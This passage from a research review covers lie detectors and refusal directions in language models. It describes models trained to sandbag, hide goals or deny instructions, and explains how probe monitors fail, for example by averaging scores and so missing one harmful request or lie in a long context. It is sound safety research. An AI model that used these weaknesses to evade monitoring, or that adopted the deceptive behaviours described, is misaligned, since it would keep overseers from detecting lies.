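Model organisms trained to imitate prompted lies probably still resemble models prompted to lie. Deception that arose during ordinary training could look different inside the model. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, also note that a planted behaviour may be confined to a small part of the model, and that alone could make it easy to detect.

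They instead studied two Qwen3 models whose developer had trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects. They selected the 90 questions that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately, on topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models usually gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which suggests that they had learned the facts. When the censored models were asked to classify their own replies as true or false, their classifications came close to the judgments of an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated data about truthfulness detected the false replies about as accurately as the censored models did.

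This is encouraging because researchers neither planted the falsehoods nor trained the probes on them. But many of the false replies deny well-documented events in the style of an official statement, and that wording may have made them easier for the probes to detect. The developer also trained these models to give such replies, so we can infer little from the result about a model that deceives to pursue a goal its developer never intended.

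### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic tested truth probes on the unmodified Claude Sonnet 3.7 in two settings, described in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). One used role-play prompts from MASK. In the other, the model answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the user asked neutrally but chose wrong answers when the user implied a harmful purpose. The researchers began each reply with an opening bracket to prevent refusals, so the setting does not show how often Claude would lie if it were free to decline.

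Three other settings used Claude models trained to follow a coded instruction and deny it, to underperform at maths unless given a password, or to conceal a goal. The probes could train on general true and false statements but not on labelled lies from these settings. A monitor facing a new kind of lie would have the same limitation. Across the five settings, the probes did worse than asking the model to classify its own statements.

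Retraining an entire model as a lie detector has not solved the problem either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that such detectors barely beat prompted models on unfamiliar cases.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. These probes detect misuse by the user rather than deception by the model, but they show what can go wrong outside short test prompts.

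The simplest one scored each token along one direction and averaged over the $n$ tokens of the prompt:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

A detector that averaged scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attack requests and 99% of those placed in very long prompts full of code. For example, if a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and the other tokens in a 900,000-token prompt all score −1, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as for harmless code. Using the highest value of a running average instead reduced misses on long prompts to 1.7%, but raised false alarms on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%.

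The probe the team selected for further tests missed 3.0% and had false alarms on 1.2%. It passes the activations through a small neural network, then takes the highest score from short windows of tokens, so it does not read a single direction. Deception probes also commonly average over a whole reply, so they could miss one lie in a long piece of work for the same reason.

Outside researchers can't verify these results for Claude or Gemini because neither Anthropic nor Google gives them access to the models' activations. They can repeat the methods on open models, since Wang and colleagues released their harm-pressure questions and Kramár and colleagues describe their probes in detail.

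### The gap in model size

Most published tests of lie detectors use open models of about 70 billion parameters or fewer. The main exception is a study by Cooney and colleagues, who tested prompted lying in 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Their two probes, the judge and a classifier based on follow-up questions all tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlations between a detector's accuracy and the model's score on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

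This is evidence against the worry that lies inevitably become harder to detect as models improve. But it covers only prompt-induced lies about trivia. The same team's trained model organisms all have 27 billion parameters, and Cooney and colleagues leave open whether the trend would hold for them.

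## Whether refusal, truth and deception share a direction with one another

To test whether refusal, truth and deception share a direction, researchers would compute all three directions in one model, use each to classify the data for the other two, and remove each to see how the other two behaviours change. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. Most of the evidence comes from comparing refusal with a related property, such as whether the model knows an answer, or from the side effects of changing refusal.

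Truth and deception are the best-studied pair, because researchers often run truth probes on lies. Ying and colleagues' truth probes worked on some deception benchmarks but barely worked on sycophantic lying, so the two concepts overlap only partly. Researchers know much less about how refusal relates to either.

### How much overlap a side effect needs

A side effect does not require two concepts to share a representation. Suppose that true and false statements differ by the unit vector $\hat{t}$, and that the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ has a cosine of $c$ with it. Removing $\hat{r}$ shrinks the gap between true and false from 1 to

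$$\lVert \hat{t} - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top \hat{t} \rVert = \sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

Removing the refusal direction leaves more than 99% of the gap when the cosine is 0.12 and 87% when it is 0.5. Truth would therefore still be easy to read even if the overlap were large, at least at the layer where the removal happens.

Adding a refusal vector of length $L$ is different, because it shifts every activation by $cL$ along the truth direction. If the vector is ten times as long as the gap between true and false statements, a cosine of $c = 0.12$ produces a shift of 1.2 times the gap. Strong steering can therefore disturb the model's representation of truth even when the cosine between the two directions is small.

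A single shared direction would imply, more specifically, that the effects run both ways and have the same sign. If weakening refusal makes a model less truthful, then making it more truthful should strengthen refusal.

### Recognising an invented subject and declining to answer

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe distinguished these questions from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things instead of declining.

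The team then measured the cosine between directions that detect invented subjects and a refusal direction, which makes the model decline. They built the refusal direction from the vectors that raise each output token's probability, subtracting the average vector for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It" from the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I". They built one detection direction the same way, subtracting the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1" from the average for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This". Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12. A detection direction computed as a difference in means had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

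The word lists can account for nearly all of the 0.12. "I" and "The" appear on the same side in both directions, and "It" appears on opposite sides. If all the token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine would be

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}}{\sqrt{10/25}\;\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11.$$

Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and almost the same value before and after chat training (0.1197 and 0.1200). They take this stability as a sign that pretraining creates the gap between detection and control. Using the same word lists each time would also produce stable cosines, so I think these numbers are weak evidence about the models' internal concepts.

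The behavioural results do not depend on the word lists. Adding the difference-in-means direction, which separated real from invented subjects perfectly, made the model decline less often and fabricate more. The team also rotated a detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. After the rotation, the model declined 60% of questions about invented treaties and similar facts, up from 13%, and wrongly declined only 1.8% of questions about real things. The rotated and original directions have a cosine of 0.97, so two nearly parallel directions can have very different effects on the model's behaviour.

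This is good evidence that recognising an unfamiliar subject and declining to answer are separate steps. It is only indirect evidence about how truth relates to safety refusals, because spotting an invented country differs from judging whether a statement is true, and the refusal direction did not come from harmful requests.

*Abstention* means declining to answer for any reason, including refusal of harmful requests. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for three reasons to abstain in Qwen3 4B: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. In the middle layers, the directions for missing knowledge and harm were relatively similar, and each affected the other kind of abstention. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less when it lacked knowledge, but hardly changed its response to harmful requests. These results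 suggest that knowledge and safety are most closely linked in this model through the decision to decline.

Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals do not end up in the same internal state. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested six models, three of them with extra refusal training, on 213 matched sets of prompts. At every layer, activations at the last token of the prompt were less similar for the two kinds of refusal than for the matched control prompts. The two kinds could still share a component, since prompts about different subjects also differ in many other ways.

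These comparisons all depend on which refusal direction is used. Joad and colleagues computed one from harmless requests that a model had refused. Its cosine similarity with the direction from refused harmful requests averaged 0.10 in one check and 0.39 in another. Comparing truth with the usual refusal direction may therefore mostly measure how truth relates to harm.

### Why removing refusal lowers TruthfulQA scores

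The most widely cited link between refusal and truth is that removing a refusal direction affects a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues measured this effect in seven models, removing either the difference-in-means direction or one they had found by optimisation.

| Model | No intervention | Difference in means removed | Optimised direction removed |
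|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered scores by an average of 5.6 points, and removing the optimised direction lowered them by 3.1 points. In the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues tested, scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

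Removing refusal lowered TruthfulQA scores but hardly changed scores on other tests that require right answers. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found the same contrast, with TruthfulQA falling by 7.1 points while MMLU and two other benchmarks moved by at most one point. This is evidence against the explanation that refusal and truth share a representation. If removing refusal also damaged the model's representation of truth, scores on the other tests should have fallen too.

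Arditi and colleagues suggest instead that TruthfulQA covers topics close to those that models are trained to refuse. Its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, and a model trained to decline requests for such material may also have learned to avoid endorsing it. They point to earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safety training, without targeting any direction, also lowered TruthfulQA scores. The drop therefore seems to accompany the loss of refusal, whichever method causes that loss.

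The optimised direction helps to weigh the two explanations. Removing it stopped refusals about as well as removing the difference in means did, but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 44% less on average. If refusal depended on the model's representation of truth, equally effective removals should do similar damage, so part of the drop from removing the difference in means must come from something else it contains. Removing the optimised direction still lowered the score in every model, by 1.8 to 4.4 points, as one would expect if some of the questions resemble requests that the model declines.

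A loss of caution could also contribute. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared models from two families with versions altered to remove refusals. On a financial decision task in Polish, the altered models gave more optimistic answers, with longer justifications and fewer words of doubt. A model that expresses less doubt might also accept popular misconceptions more readily, though the study covers only one task and one supplier of altered models.

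*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also suggests that refusal directions affect more than responses to harmful requests. Researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Removing the refusal direction made the models better at distinguishing these trials from ones with no inserted concept. The best gains ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points across five models, while removing a random direction of the same size mostly brought no gain. The refusal direction may carry a general tendency to deny things, which had hidden what the models could detect. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting a refusal direction tended to turn "No" into "Certainly" for harmless requests. Since a correct answer about a misconception often denies a popular belief, weakening the tendency to deny things would lower TruthfulQA scores without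 changing how the model represents truth.

The resemblance to refused requests and a loss of caution explain the results better than a shared truth representation does. Two measurements would test this more directly. If scores fell as much on harmless food myths as on conspiracy theories, that resemblance could not be the main cause. If a truth probe worked as well after refusal was removed as it did before, the representation of truth would be intact.

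### Changing truthfulness and measuring refusal

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned a model to be more truthful and found that it refused fewer harmful requests. One shared direction cannot easily explain this result. Removing refusal makes models less truthful on TruthfulQA, so if refusal and truthfulness shared a direction, the more truthful model should have refused more. The paper attributes the drop in refusals to an overlap between the attention heads involved in hallucination (stating invented facts) and those involved in refusal. As with Pandey's results on sycophancy, this overlap does not mean that the two behaviors use the same direction.

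*SteeringSafety* (2025) also found that suppressing refusal shifted nearly every other safety-related measure, while successful attempts to reduce hallucination mostly had small side effects. In one of the exceptions, steering against hallucination left a model partly willing to answer harmful requests. The difference in side effects may partly reflect the strength of the interventions, since refusal is much easier to control than hallucination.

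The most consistent link is between refusal and sycophancy. In *SteeringSafety*, suppressing refusal increased sycophancy. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) compared steering vectors for various behaviours with the refusal direction in six models. The sycophancy vector consistently pointed partly away from refusal, and adding it made attacks on the models' safety training more successful. Across behaviours, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted its effect on these attacks. But sycophancy and answering a harmful request both involve giving users what they want, so the common element could be compliance rather than deception.

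For comparison, *ORBIT* (2026) computed vectors for 13 traits and found a cosine of 0.76 between deception and dishonesty, which are close to synonyms. Honesty and dishonesty had a cosine of about −0.52, and most other pairs were close to zero. Cosines between vectors for near-synonyms can therefore be far larger than the ones between refusal and knowledge.

### The character the model is playing

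Refusal, truthfulness and honesty could also vary together without sharing a direction specific to them. Chat training teaches a model to play a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so all three behaviours might change at once if the model started playing a different character.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures such slips in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five prompts. They averaged the activations over the replies for each role, then subtracted the mean over all roles from the mean for the model's default character. The resulting assistant axis closely matched the direction along which the roles varied most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

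The team tested the axis on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character likely to cooperate with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a character. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful replies substantially but raised refusals only slightly. The models usually answered harmlessly instead, for example by recommending boycotts to someone who asked how to disrupt polluting businesses.

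Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls below a threshold $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here $v$ is the unit vector along the axis. With a threshold of 2, capping raises a component of −1 along the axis to 2 and leaves a component of 5 unchanged. Capping activations in several layers of the Qwen and Llama models cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team did not test truthfulness or lying.

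The axis seems to be largely separate from refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that the cosine between the two was −0.118 in a Llama model and −0.060 in a Qwen model, while random vectors stayed within 0.05 of zero. A slightly negative cosine fits the finding that steering towards the assistant mostly redirects answers instead of causing refusals. Distance from the assistant also doesn't measure bad intentions. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from it, though the demon gave more harmful replies.

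*Who's asking?* (2024) studied how a model's picture of its user affects refusal and found much higher cosines. The refusal vector had a cosine of 0.88 with a vector for a selfish user, 0.76 with one for a power-seeking user and 0.74 with one for a lawbreaking user. It makes sense that a model would refuse people it takes to be malicious, but the answer format can also inflate such cosines. The study found that persona vectors built from examples answered "Yes" resembled one another whatever they described.

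#### Personas that deceive

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) applied the role-playing method to deception to get the axis that Al Zami and colleagues later extended. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters and seven honest ones, and each character answered ten questions about what to disclose, such as how much to tell a colleague taking over a troubled project. The deception axis is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

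The axis did better than chance when used directly as a classifier on several deception datasets that had not gone into building it. Probes trained on only the three main directions of variation among the characters transferred better between most pairs of datasets, though they sometimes scored lower on the dataset they were trained on. When Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the axis in Llama 3.3 70B, it ranked false denials of hazardous knowledge backwards at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.148.

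Mahadik and Skapars also combined the deceptive characters with sycophantic ones, such as a flatterer and a yes-man. Probes restricted to the combined directions often transferred better between deception and sycophancy than ordinary probes did. This is only modest evidence of a common factor, because a direction built from both sets of characters can add two unrelated signals. They did not compare either version of the axis with a refusal direction or test either one on plain true and false statements.

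### A direction for broad misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets converged on a similar direction for this behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that all these models started from the same released model, so the evidence does not show that models in general converge in this way. Some of the similarity may come from the common starting point.

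The direction is a difference in means from layer 24. Removing it at every layer reduced one model's misaligned replies from 17% to 0.25%. The model had been fine-tuned with an adapter, a small set of added weights, and removing the direction from the adapter's contribution alone reduced misaligned replies only to 13%. Most of the activity along the direction therefore seems to arise in later layers, in response to other changes the adapter makes.

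This direction has the strongest measured effect of the three candidates on the behaviour it was built to capture. But both experiments counted misaligned replies, not refusals or false statements. A misaligned reply may contain harmful advice, a lie or neither, so the fall from 17% to 0.25% does not establish whether the direction controls harmful advice, lying or something else. Measuring refusal rates and truth-probe scores in the same fine-tuned models, with and without the direction, would show whether it affects either.
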